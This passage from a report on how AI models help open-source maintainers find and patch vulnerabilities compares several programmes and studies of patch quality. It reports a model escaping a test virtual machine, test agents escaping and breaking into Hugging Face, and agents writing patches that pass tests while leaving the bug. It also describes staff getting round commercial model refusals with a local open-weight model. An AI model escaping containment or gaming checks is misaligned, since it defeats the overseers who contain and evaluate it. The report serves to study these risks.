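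Identity checks raise different objections. Volunteers may use a pseudonym because they fear harassment, have an employer who might object to their hobby, or live under a hostile government. A volunteer who shares Depierre's view that maintainers owe users nothing may resent having to send a passport to a large company to do unpaid repairs on software the company uses. Confidentiality is also a concern, because a maintainer who discusses an unpublished flaw with a hosted model leaves a description of it on the provider's servers, and vetted individuals cannot opt out of Anthropic's data retention.

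Attackers can still use AI on these projects, and outsiders can still send the maintainers reports written with it. People who want to help have to follow each project's rules. A project with a ban like Gentoo's cannot accept a patch that a model wrote. A confirmed finding with a file that reproduces the crash would be more useful there, and a person would then have to write the repair.

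## Patch the Planet and the MDASH pilot: engineers who use the models for maintainers

Maintainers without access to a restricted model can still benefit from it if engineers elsewhere run it, check its findings and send them the results. Security companies already did similar work with older tools. For example, OpenRefactory planned to scan 10,000 leading Java, Python and Go libraries with its own software under an Alpha-Omega grant, according to OpenSSF's *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale*. Its staff checked the results by hand and worked with maintainers on repairs.

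In 2026, two programmes had engineers use frontier models on behalf of maintainers. In June, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet. OpenAI pays the engineers and supplies the models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had released only to vetted defenders. In November, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reported on a pilot with Microsoft's AI vulnerability scanner, codenamed MDASH.

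In both programmes, someone checks the findings before a maintainer sees them. Anthropic offers its OSS Scanner without that step, as a fast track for projects that don't want to wait for human review. Maintainers check the scanner's findings themselves, as curl's did with their 45.

### From the first conversation to the release

Patch the Planet's engineers follow roughly these steps, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*:

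1. The engineers ask the maintainers where they want help, what earlier reviews covered and which attacks the software should withstand. If the project has no threat model, they can draft one.
2. They use the model to search for flaws. It can read the code, build fuzzers or look for relatives of flaws that already have a CVE. It can also give the same input to two libraries that implement the same standard, since one of them may have a bug if they respond differently.
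3. Software removes duplicates and likely false positives. In the search for relatives of old flaws, for instance, two separate model-based checks look for false positives before anything goes to an engineer.
4. An engineer reproduces each remaining flaw, compares it with the threat model and corrects the severity rating.
5. The engineer drafts a fix and tests it, unless the maintainers would rather write their own.
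6. The maintainers review the change and decide whether to accept it.
7. The maintainers release a new version and decide how to disclose the flaw.

Trail of Bits found duplicate reports the easiest problem to solve, because even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones, especially when given the lines of code it concerns. False positives and severity ratings are harder. Without guidance, the models rated everything as critical. The security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, greatly reduced false positives, much as Apache's threat models were meant to do.

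The model saves the most labour in step 2. GPT-5.5-Cyber was told to find remotely exploitable bugs, but not how to look for them. It built a complete fuzzing setup for the compression library zlib in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

Safety is another reason for specialists to run these models. When Trail of Bits asked the later GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine (a simulated computer meant to contain it), the model escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three unknown flaws. A volunteer running the model on a personal laptop would probably have weaker defences than a security company.

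### The first week

By 22 June, when OpenAI announced the programme, more than 30 projects had joined and engineers had spent five days working on 19 of them. These included curl, the programming languages Python and Go, the Python package registry PyPI, the encryption library RustCrypto and aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. OpenAI also gave the projects ChatGPT Pro, credits for its models and conditional access to Codex Security.

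Trail of Bits counted 64 pull requests, 37 of them merged, and 51 public issues, 19 of which the projects had closed with a fix. The count leaves out most of the flaws that engineers reported privately. The two totals also do not add up to 115 separate flaws, because some of the pull requests repair problems described in the issues and others have little to do with vulnerabilities. In RustCrypto, for example, the engineers proposed support for another data format.

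Maintainers wrote at least nine of the 37 merged changes, according to the public list by Trail of Bits (2026), although Trail of Bits wrote of the 37, "We showed up with the patches." Eight of the nine were for aiohttp, where the engineers had privately reported a group of flaws, including one that could send login credentials to the wrong site. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

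Go's maintainers asked for issues without patches. The engineers filed 18, and all were still open when Trail of Bits updated the list on 22 June. Several look minor, such as one about how Go can create a certificate with the serial number zero.

These cases qualify the claim that maintainers mainly need fixes. A team that knows its code well and has time to act may need only an accurate report, and may prefer to write the fix itself because it will have to maintain the code. Asking first, as Trail of Bits did with Go, takes little effort.

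### What maintainers had merged by November

According to the running tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, the programme covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues by early November. Of those issues, 679 (33%) had patches. Maintainers had merged 472 of the patches, and the other 207 were still open.

The other 1,376 issues, an average of 19 per codebase, had no patch. Trail of Bits advertises "patches, not just findings", but two thirds of the issues it had reported by then still lacked patches. That share may fall if the engineers keep working through the list.

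The tally also can't show how often maintainers disagreed with the engineers. The merged and open patches add up to exactly 679, so the count includes no rejected patches, and it has no category for issues that turned out to be harmless. Maintainers may have rejected very few patches, or Trail of Bits may have removed the rejected ones from the count.

The same page quotes nine unnamed maintainers. Trail of Bits chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence of how satisfied maintainers are in general, but they show what these participants found useful. One maintainer wrote that every finding was correct and that the patches worked after small adjustments. The same maintainer said that most reports other people produced with AI identified a real bug but misjudged the project's security model. Another was glad to have an experienced cryptography reviewer handle triage and prepare patches.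 A third said the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had had a security audit the year before and many people had since run AI tools on it.

Some of the praise also suggests that maintainers have a lot of work ahead. One project now has hundreds of bug reports, many but not all with a proposed fix. A maintainer of another project wrote, "It will take us a while to get through them all."

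### MDASH: from thousands of findings to 99 reports

Microsoft built MDASH to search large codebases, including its own, for vulnerabilities. MeriTalk reports that the scanner uses several AI models and checks whether an attacker could reach a suspected flaw. In ordinary use, its validated findings appear as alerts in GitHub's security product, according to Microsoft's *beyond the benchmark advancing security at ai speed* (2026).

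In the open-source pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six widely used projects with suggested fixes. Wolf and Cochran (2026) described the results on 17 November in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. GitHub says maintainers have already fixed more than half of the flaws.

If there were at least 2,000 raw findings, GitHub and Microsoft discarded at least 95% of them before a maintainer had to read anything. The discarded findings were not necessarily false, because a scanner can report one bug many times or report a real mistake in code that no attacker can reach. Strict filtering may also remove some genuine flaws that an attacker with a similar tool would find, but it is usually worthwhile for a team that already has more reports than it can handle.

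In separate work, Microsoft's researchers also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. They sent the kernel's developers 59 bug reports, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs, according to *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). The number of CVEs is a poor measure of severity because the kernel's CVE team assigns them to bug fixes very liberally. The researchers also built eight working exploits that gave an ordinary account administrator privileges, which is stronger evidence of severity.

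### Labour per accepted fix

The table compares these programmes with Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects.

| Programme | Date in 2026 | Projects or codebases | Reports | Fixes | Fixes as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scans | 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet | Early November | 72 | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| MDASH on the Linux kernel | 11 November | 1 | 59 | 38 | 64% |
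| MDASH pilot | 17 November | 6 | 99 | At least 50 | More than 50% |

Anthropic counts a patch when the maintainer releases it, while Trail of Bits counts it when the maintainer merges it, which can be weeks earlier. Many of Trail of Bits' issues are not vulnerabilities. The programmes also gave maintainers different amounts of time.

Differences in checking and selection seem the more likely explanations for Anthropic's low share. Most of its reports went out without an outside firm's review, and they went to hundreds of projects, many of which may have had nobody free to answer. Patch the Planet's engineers worked with maintainers who had agreed to take part. Sending too many reports to each project does not explain the low share, because Anthropic sent an average of 7.5 per project, compared with about 17 in the MDASH pilot and 29 per codebase in Patch the Planet.

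Trail of Bits does not give the hours behind its tally, so these estimates are rough. It assigned "dozens" of engineers in the first week. If that means at least 24 people working five eight-hour days, they spent at least 960 hours, or about 26 for each of the 37 merged changes. The programme now offers each codebase one week from one engineer. If all 72 codebases had received that by November, the total would be 2,880 hours, or about six for each of the 472 merged patches. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for an expert, each of those patches would cost about $600 to $1,500, excluding the cost of running the models.

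The apparent fall from 26 hours to six does not mean the engineers became four times as fast, because in the first week maintainers had hardly had time to review anything and the engineers were also building tools they used later. The six-hour figure is probably too low, because the initial projects had more than one engineer each on average. It also leaves out the work of the maintainers and of HackerOne and Calif, companies that help with triage, disclosure and further searches.

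In 2025, Trail of Bits engineers had more than 375 pull requests merged in over 90 open-source projects, or about seven a week. Patch the Planet averaged more than 20 a week. Its count includes fixes that maintainers wrote, and OpenAI was paying for a lot of extra staff time, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the models.

For MDASH, labour per fix depends mostly on how many raw findings a person has to examine. Suppose there are 3,000 findings, each takes an engineer half an hour to check, and 50 lead to fixes. Checking them all would take 1,500 hours, or 30 per fix. If software first removed all but 300, checking would take 150 hours, or three per fix, plus the time to prepare the suggested repairs. Better automatic filtering could therefore save more labour than a model that finds twice as many flaws.

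### How much time maintainers gain

All these estimates are of outside engineers' hours, but volunteers' hours are scarcer. The hypothetical team of five maintainers from the discussion of curl has 100 hours a month for security. Suppose Patch the Planet sends it 28 issues, nine of them with patches, which is close to the average per codebase. Suppose also that the reports are good enough that checking each one takes an hour instead of three, and that a repair takes eight hours, or four if a patch is attached.

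| | Patches for 9 of 28 issues | Patches for all 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the reports | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| Finishing repairs that have a patch | 36 hours | 112 hours |
| Writing the remaining repairs | 152 hours | 0 hours |
| Total | 216 hours | 140 hours |

Even with a patch for every issue, handling them all would take up the team's security time for about six weeks. With patches for a third of them, it would take more than two months. The team could postpone minor issues, but other people would keep sending reports in the meantime. Outside engineers greatly reduce the work needed to repair each flaw, but they can still increase a maintainer's total workload for a while.

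The engineers can triage reports the project has already received, as well as look for new flaws. They can also help the maintainers write down what counts as a vulnerability. Trail of Bits recommends a file called AGENTS.md, which tells AI models which of a project's documents to consult. A researcher whose model reads that file may discard a false finding before sending it. The project benefits for as long as the file is accurate, although it can't make careless reporters use the file.

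Valsorda doubts that outsiders can contribute much to triage unless the maintainers already trust them. Otherwise the maintainers have to check an outsider's conclusions just as they would check a model's. Patch the Planet is consistent with this view, because Trail of Bits has worked with open-source projects for more than a decade. Its 2025 contributions included significant work on Sigstore, a software-signing system that was among the program's first participants. An unknown company offering the same service would save maintainers less time at first.

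The engineers can also only remove duplicates among the reports they can see. Curl has received findings from Patch the Planet's engineers, OSS Scanner and Aisle, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all searched the Linux kernel. None of these companies can see what the others have reported privately, so the maintainers still have to recognise those duplicates.

### Which projects get an engineer

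Most of the first participants are well-known projects, and the application form calls for software that "the world depends on". Starting with them protects many users per hour of work. These projects also tend to have responsive maintainers, documents describing how the software should behave, and an established way to receive reports, so their results probably overstate what the same engineer could achieve in a neglected library. Maintainers have to apply, which again excludes those too busy to look for help.

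Small teams are common even among important projects. OpenAI cites Linux Foundation and Harvard research on widely used projects. In 94% of those projects, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. On npm alone, about 6,500 packages with more than a million monthly downloads have a single maintainer. Giving each of those packages one engineer for one week would take about 140 engineer-years, assuming 46 working weeks a year. At the hypothetical salary of $200,000 used earlier, this would cost $28 million, less than the $35 million in model credits that Anthropic has set aside for open source.

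The AI companies could afford that, and many small packages would need far less than a week. Hiring would be harder, because the engineers must be able to judge unfamiliar code and get along with its maintainers. Somebody would also have to contact thousands of people who never applied. A more realistic plan would use the models to check simple packages and reserve engineers for packages that handle data from strangers or have a serious confirmed flaw.

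### After the engineers leave

Under the current offer, a Trail of Bits engineer works on a project for one week, and the maintainers get ChatGPT Pro for six months. By contrast, a resident engineer at a foundation can answer questions about a patch long afterward. Patch the Planet tries to make up for the short stay by leaving useful tools behind. Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, said in Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored* (2026) that its engineers spend as much time improving how projects develop software as finding and fixing bugs.

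For Python's website, for example, the engineers added zizmor, a tool that checks the scripts that automatically build and test the site, and fixed everything it had flagged. Zizmor now runs as part of the project's normal process, so the maintainers can catch similar mistakes without OpenAI's models or more help from the engineers. New tests also keep being useful, because they will fail if somebody reintroduces an old bug.

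A fuzzer needs more attention because somebody has to update it as the code changes, pay for the computing, and triage each new crash. If the project has nobody to do this, the maintainers may switch the fuzzer off or end up with another source of reports they cannot handle. Trail of Bits has published two add-ons for AI agents that could help, one for writing patches and one for checking whether a patch broke something else. Maintainers would still need a model to run them once the free subscription ends.

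GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund focuses more on training maintainers. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, participants used the training and expert support to secure their workflows and plan for incidents, and some tried GitHub's AI tool for triage and repairs. The project keeps those skills for as long as the maintainer stays. But training takes volunteers' time, and they still have to write the patches afterward, so training suits maintainers who want to do more security work better than those who are already overloaded.

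Projects will need some lasting capacity to handle vulnerability reports either way, because new ones keep coming. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 CVEs published from January to 29 October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same period of 2025. If a report arrives a month after a Trail of Bits engineer has left, the maintainers have to triage it themselves, though with better tests and documentation than before.

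## Tests of what the models can find and repair

After the outside engineers leave, maintainers handle new reports with whatever model they can get. Applying for access to a restricted model is worth the trouble only if it finds or repairs flaws that a public one can't. The evidence on finding flaws is much better than the evidence on repairing them. Lbath and colleagues reviewed the evidence published up to early November 2026 and judged repair the least measured part of the subject, although maintainers are short of repairs.

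### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

The most widely reported test of repair comes from the research team at 1Password, the password manager company. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (an acronym for patches that look like fixes but contain faults), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models write patches for six serious flaws in open-source software. The flaws were Copy Fail in the Linux kernel and one each in the browser Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message-passing system ActiveMQ, the Spring AI library and Google's Gemini command-line tool.

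All six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the official fixes in training. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet explains that tests on older flaws inflate the success rate, because a model may remember the answer. The team also chose flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths, so the results provide little evidence about simple repairs.

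The models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the relaxed safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted users. They worked in three ways: writing a patch in one go, revising it after an automatic check, or exploring the code freely. Each flaw had nine prompts, which imitated developers with different styles and levels of knowledge. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. The models made 20 attempts at each combination, producing 6,480 patches in total. The team excluded 400 of these because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

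A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing anything else the program does. Both models graded every patch, and the team averaged their grades. The table combines the results in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which the company revised on 26 October, with the breakdown of failures in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

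| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Closes the flaw and wrongly changes nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closes the flaw but changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Closes the flaw but adds a new one | 2.3% |
| Leaves the flaw open and adds a new one | 2.2% |

Patches in the second row might reject valid input as well as malicious input, or replace a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. In Spring AI, for example, the models often neutralised certain characters in a user's input so that an attack could not reach an unsafe component. An attacker may find another input that gets through, so a proper fix would replace the component.

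Results differed widely between the six flaws, which the averages do not show, and critics found many faults in the study. The study had criticised Trail of Bits' patches for Patch the Planet, and Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises the main points: some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and 1Password used the default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Trail of Bits counted 86% of 3,067 patches as blocking the exploit supplied with the task, but concedes that blocking one exploit is much less than a repair.

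Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper contained arithmetic errors and overlooked earlier work, such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that 1Password had no human baseline. 1Password's paper does examine human repairs in two projects, and in both the maintainers' first fix was also defective. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate for human repairs. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw, but those fixes were not selected for difficulty, so that rate isn't a fair comparison for 1Password's results.

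Even when the models received only correct information about the flaw and its fix, their success rate was just 31%, so the misleading prompts do not explain most of the failures. The default settings and the limits on testing may matter more, and 1Password now acknowledges that its constraints may have held the models back. The revised paper's title is also narrower, referring to "complex, novel vulnerabilities" instead of vulnerabilities in general.

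Both models are now out of date, as Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. CyberScoop notes that 1Password did not test Mythos. 1Password had vetted access to the models it tested, but vetting mainly reduces refusals and does not make a model better at programming. The study therefore cannot show how well a maintainer with a restricted model would do.

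### A patch that passes the test and leaves the bug

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a stricter study with newer models, found a similar problem. It tested 11 AI agents on 213 repairs to C and C++ programs. One of its examples comes from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby.

Mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments (the values it passes to the function), the compiler hands them over one by one. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into a list first. The virtual machine counts the arguments to decide whether to expect a list.

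In one kind of call, the program crashed in the virtual machine because of a mistake in the compiler. The compiler left two extra values out of its count, so it passed 15 arguments without packing them into a list. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as a list and read memory that it should not have accessed.

The maintainers corrected the compiler's count. The AI agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value was a list before reading it. This stopped the reported crash, so the patch passed the test, but the compiler still miscounted. Similar calls that go through other parts of the virtual machine, where the agent had added no check, still crashed. If the first argument was a list, it passed the new check and the program silently used the wrong values. The user would then get a wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a crash.

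Agents often patch the code where the program crashed, even when the developers fixed the bug elsewhere. Shen and colleagues first examined an older benchmark, in which a patch passes if the file that triggered the crash no longer does so. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of its tasks. In 92 tasks, the developers had made their fix outside the functions that were running at the time of the crash, but Codex changed one of those functions 64% of the time. Memorized fixes also inflated the results, since about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own.

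For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues therefore used only flaws whose cause lay elsewhere. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and changed the surrounding lines so that an agent could not simply repeat a fix it had seen.

### What tests and a maintainer's knowledge add

PatchBench also shows how much each kind of check catches. The three best agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when the only check was the original crashing file. The pass rate fell to between 75% and 82% when Shen and colleagues added other crashing files generated with a fuzzer. It fell to roughly 50% when they also ran the project's own tests and compared the program's output on harmless files with that of a correctly repaired copy. According to Wheeler, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 of the 213 were not solved by any agent. Giving the agents a larger budget did not help.

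A single reproduction case is therefore a weak test of a patch, though it is very useful for confirming that the flaw exists. Several different cases make a much better test. Regression tests, which check that the program still does what it did before, caught at least as many bad patches as the extra crashing files did. A small library may have few such tests, and writing some before asking a model for a repair could then be the best use of a maintainer's time.

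No set of tests covers everything a program should do, and the maintainer is often the only person who knows the rest. She may recognise at once that a mistake appearing in mruby's virtual machine originates elsewhere. But she can also mislead the model. 山下 (2026), in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, reports from 1Password's revised paper that the models succeeded 24.7% of the time without any advice on how to fix the flaw, but only 7.4% of the time with a plausible but wrong suggestion. They sometimes followed the suggestion even after finding evidence against it in the code.

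If correct advice raises success to 31%, a maintainer should suggest a fix only when she is at least about 73% sure of it, because below that the risk of misleading the model outweighs the benefit. This threshold is rough, since the averages come from only six flaws, but it suggests that maintainers should give a model the facts of the failure and leave guesses about the fix out of the prompt.

Anthropic told 1Password that patch generation has outpaced verification. It recommends running patched programs instead of just inspecting the code, with experts as the final reviewers. Models can do some of the reviewing. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which a model's verdict on a patch matched a careful human reading 85% of the time. At that rate, a model could discard many bad patches early, but a maintainer could not safely release the rest without reading them.

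An attempted patch, including the automatic check, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. At a 26% success rate, each clean fix cost roughly $8 to $11, far less than an hour of an expert's time. The greater expense is the time spent working out which patches are clean. Suppose a maintainer needs eight hours to make a repair by hand and two hours to check a model's patch properly. She checks one patch and writes her own if it is bad.

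| Share of patches that are clean | Average hours per repair |
|---|---|
| No model | 8.0 |
| 26%, as in 1Password's study | 7.9 |
| 50%, roughly as for PatchBench's best agents | 6.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 |

At 26%, the model saves the maintainer almost no time. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer often needs as much understanding to judge a patch as to write one. If so, checking would take longer than two hours, and she would lose time by using the model. However, checking a bad patch may also teach her something about the flaw and shorten her own repair.

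### Studies with better results

An 80% success rate is plausible for ordinary flaws. Lbath and colleagues report a benchmark of real CVEs on which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, fixed 80%. These results don't contradict those from 1Password or PatchBench, because success rates depend heavily on the difficulty of the flaws and the strictness of the checks. Codex, for example, scored 97.3% on the older benchmark. The results do suggest that a free model can fix ordinary flaws about as well as a good commercial one.

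The best figure comes from Defense Factory, OpenAI's repair system for selected partners. OpenAI reported that by September 2026, only 0.53% of the system's fixes had to be withdrawn after going into use. But a fix is withdrawn only if somebody notices a problem, and one like that in the mruby patch could go unnoticed for a long time. The figure also counts only fixes that had already passed the system's own checks.

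Maintainers' decisions give some independent evidence of what the models can repair. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Linux kernel maintainers merged every backport submitted by the developers of another agent, PortGPT. Backports are easier than new repairs. PortGPT can also use open-weight models, so maintainers could use it to close the backport gaps that Nisimi found.

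### Ten cheap models and 95 known flaws

Cheap models also do well at finding flaws, with some help. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten of them could rediscover 95 vulnerabilities in eight projects, including curl, OpenSSL and Apache's web server. The researchers work for Aisle, the security company that helped curl, and Aisle's own AI system had first found the vulnerabilities.

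Five of the models were open-weight and five were the small, inexpensive versions that companies sell alongside their best models. Each ran inside the same scaffold, which is software that decides what a model reads and in what order it works:

1. The scaffold gives the model one to seven files to examine, including the one with the flaw.
2. In half of the runs, the model first writes a short briefing on what the code does and where an outsider's data enters it.
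3. The model reports up to five suspected flaws.
4. Three rounds of review look for reasons to reject each finding, and a final review decides.
5. A larger model compares the surviving findings with the known flaw. It gives credit only if the location, cause, conditions for attack and effect all match.

Each model went through the 95 flaws four times with the briefing and four times without. The best, GPT-5.6 luna, rediscovered 65 of them (68%) over four passes. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62, and six of the ten models found at least 50. A single pass found about two thirds as many flaws as four passes.

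Combining models worked even better than running one model repeatedly. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. A maintainer with a small budget might do better to run several cheap models than one expensive one. The briefing barely changed the number of flaws found but produced more findings to check.

Results depended strongly on the programming language. The median model rediscovered 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Of the 11 flaws that every model missed when given the briefing, nine were in C. Simecek and colleagues suspect that an attack on a web application is often visible within the files the model reads, whereas a flaw in C may depend on a long series of earlier calls elsewhere in the code. Many libraries at the bottom of the dependency chain, like Wren's image library in the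 earlier example, are written in C.

The scaffold also always told the models which files to examine, so they did not have to decide where to look. If they had to search a whole project, they would produce many more irrelevant findings. Without the briefing, the ten models made 1,664 distinct findings in 950 tests and rediscovered the flaw in 493 of those tests. That leaves about 1.2 other findings per test. Suppose a library has 100 groups of files, two of which contain a serious flaw, and every group produces other findings at that rate. The maintainer would have to check about 120 other findings to catch one or two serious flaws. At an hour each, that is more than a month's work for the team of five volunteers from the curl example.

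Nobody checked those extra findings, so some may be real flaws. The study also can't be used to estimate a rate of false alarms, because every group of files had a known flaw. Aisle sells AI security tools and built the test from its own discoveries, which favours flaws that an AI system can find. All 95 flaws were public, so some models may have seen them in training. The results are good evidence that a cheap model can recognise many serious flaws when given the right file, but not that it can replace Mythos for searching a large codebase.

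### How far open-weight models are behind

Lbath and colleagues graded systems by how often their findings were correct and how thoroughly experts had already examined the code. Only systems restricted to partners earned the highest grade, which required expert accuracy in code that people and fuzzers had studied for years. Mythos Preview earned it in May 2026. Public and open-weight systems had also reached expert accuracy by October, but on less thoroughly examined code.

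Mythos Preview's findings varied from project to project too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* accepts that the model found little in curl but doesn't treat this as decisive, because Firefox and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite.

According to Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, Britain's AI Security Institute judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, to be four to seven months behind the best models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, also an open-weight model. The British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it together and placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models.

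GLM 5.3 followed in August. The US centre called it the most capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American ones. When Anthropic tested both models at building complete exploits for the software inside web browsers, GLM 5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The older GLM-5.2 had scored well under half of Mythos Preview's result in the exploit-building test that Mosk cites, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

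The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. The table gives the estimates that Lbath and colleagues made or collected.

| Measure | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|
| US government evaluation of GLM 5.3 | About 4 months |
| British AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Finding flaws unaided in real software, with most findings correct | About 10 months |
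| The same, with an expert's accuracy | About 14 months |

The intervals in the last two rows are upper limits, because they end when somebody documented such a use, possibly long after a suitable model came out. They also start from the first AI system of any kind to reach that level, in both cases in 2025, before Anthropic restricted any model. Anthropic has since released stronger versions of Mythos, so GLM 5.3 has caught up with April's restricted model but not necessarily with the current one.

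### Whether restricted access matters

One view is that restrictions give defenders a head start, so the people who can repair the most widely used code should have the models first. For open-source software, those people are the maintainers. The estimates above support the idea of a head start, since a delay of four to eight months is long enough to repair many flaws. Companies that own their code seem to have used the time well. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many vulnerabilities in their own software in the first ten months of 2026 as a year earlier, while outside researchers and bounty programmes published 1.6 times as many. However, they could not determine how much of this was due to restricted models.

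Others think public models are already good enough for most of the work, and that money and labour are scarcer. Aspen Digital writes that vulnerability discovery "has stopped being the constraint". It wants governments to help defenders get models rather than restrict access, but warns that models without people to check the results produce "noise without signal". Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on reviews, patches and backports than on finding more vulnerabilities.

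HoF-Bench and GLM 5.3 support the claim about public models. The best evidence on labour is the share of reported flaws that maintainers fix. By November, they had fixed about 25% of the flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside firm had reviewed them, but only 5% of those it sent directly. Claude found both groups, so a better model cannot easily explain the difference. The review may not account for all of it either, because the firms look at the most serious candidates first and the two groups may differ in age. The labour shortage is older than these models. Between 2019 and 2023, Linux kernel developers fixed only 26% of reports within 90 days when they came from syzbot, an automatic fuzzer.

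Programmes that send fewer, carefully checked reports get a much larger share of flaws fixed. Maintainers and vendors had fixed 94% of the flaws reported by Google's AI system Big Sleep by October 2026. Google's older, human-run Project Zero had reached 93% for 2019 to 2021. Both programmes chose different targets and reported far fewer flaws (87 for Big Sleep and 376 for Project Zero), so a volunteer project might not match those rates. Still, the human team and the AI system had similar rates, so checked reports and owners able to act on them probably matter more than the model.

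Restricted access solves the problem of model refusals, which money can't. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. A maintainer could do the same when a commercial model refuses to write an exploit.

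The case for giving maintainers a restricted model is strongest for heavily studied C projects such as OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. Cheap models did worst on C in Aisle's test, and Mythos Preview has found vulnerabilities in code that experts had already searched. For a JavaScript library with one maintainer, several cheap models and a few days of paid help from an engineer would probably achieve more than a restricted model. The case that restricted models write better repairs is weaker, because apart from OpenAI's figure for its own system, there is little evidence of how many of their patches are correct.

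The value of a head start also depends on the labour available to use it. A four-month delay would give the five volunteers from the curl example 400 hours, enough to triage and repair about 36 confirmed flaws. Adding four months or paying for another 100 hours a month would double that, but no AI company can promise the extra months, because it doesn't control when others release open-weight models.

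## Athena, Lightwell, Akrites and Gold Eagle: who receives pooled fixes first

Companies with access to the strongest models often find flaws in libraries they don't maintain. A bank may have nobody who can repair one, and the library's maintainer may already have months of work waiting. In 2026 several organisations set up clearing houses to pool these findings and distribute fixes. Poireault counted at least five initiatives launched within two months to speed up open-source repairs. Some deliver a fix to paying customers before the maintainer has released one.

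### How a clearing house handles one flaw

Chainguard launched Athena on 15 June 2026. In Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, the company illustrates the process with a memory bug in a widely used parsing library, which other programs include as a transitive dependency. Saini, in *Thought Leadership*, a critique for the British open-source organisation OpenUK, adds some of the terms. The steps are:

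1. A member submits the flaw through an encrypted portal, anonymously if it wishes. It chooses who may see the finding and how long the embargo lasts.
2. Athena removes duplicates, traces when the flaw entered the code and checks whether the latest version already contains a fix.
3. Chainguard writes a fix under embargo and builds a patched copy of the library.
4. Members get that copy through Chainguard Libraries, the company's commercial package service, before the flaw becomes public.
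5. Security companies that have joined as "cyber partners" receive details of the flaw, so that they can block attacks on their own customers.
6. Athena hands the fix to Akrites, a separate Linux Foundation project, which takes it to the maintainer and coordinates disclosure.

The maintainer does not appear until step 6. By then Athena's members may have been running the repaired library for weeks.

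Step 5 could help organisations that are slow to update. Each partner describes which software it covers, what kinds of attack it can stop and how much warning it needs. Chainguard's staff check the description by hand, and the partner then automatically receives only the flaws that match. If the hospital in the Log4j example bought network protection from a partner such as Akamai, it might be safe from some attacks months before it installed the fix.

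The latest upstream versions already fix many of the flaws that Athena receives. Maintainers often fixed them without knowing it, so nobody requested a CVE and most scanners don't warn people who still run an older version. Athena publishes records of these flaws in OSV, a format that scanners can read. Affected users then have to upgrade or find a backport.

### Operators, members and terms

The table compares the four clearing houses on their published terms.

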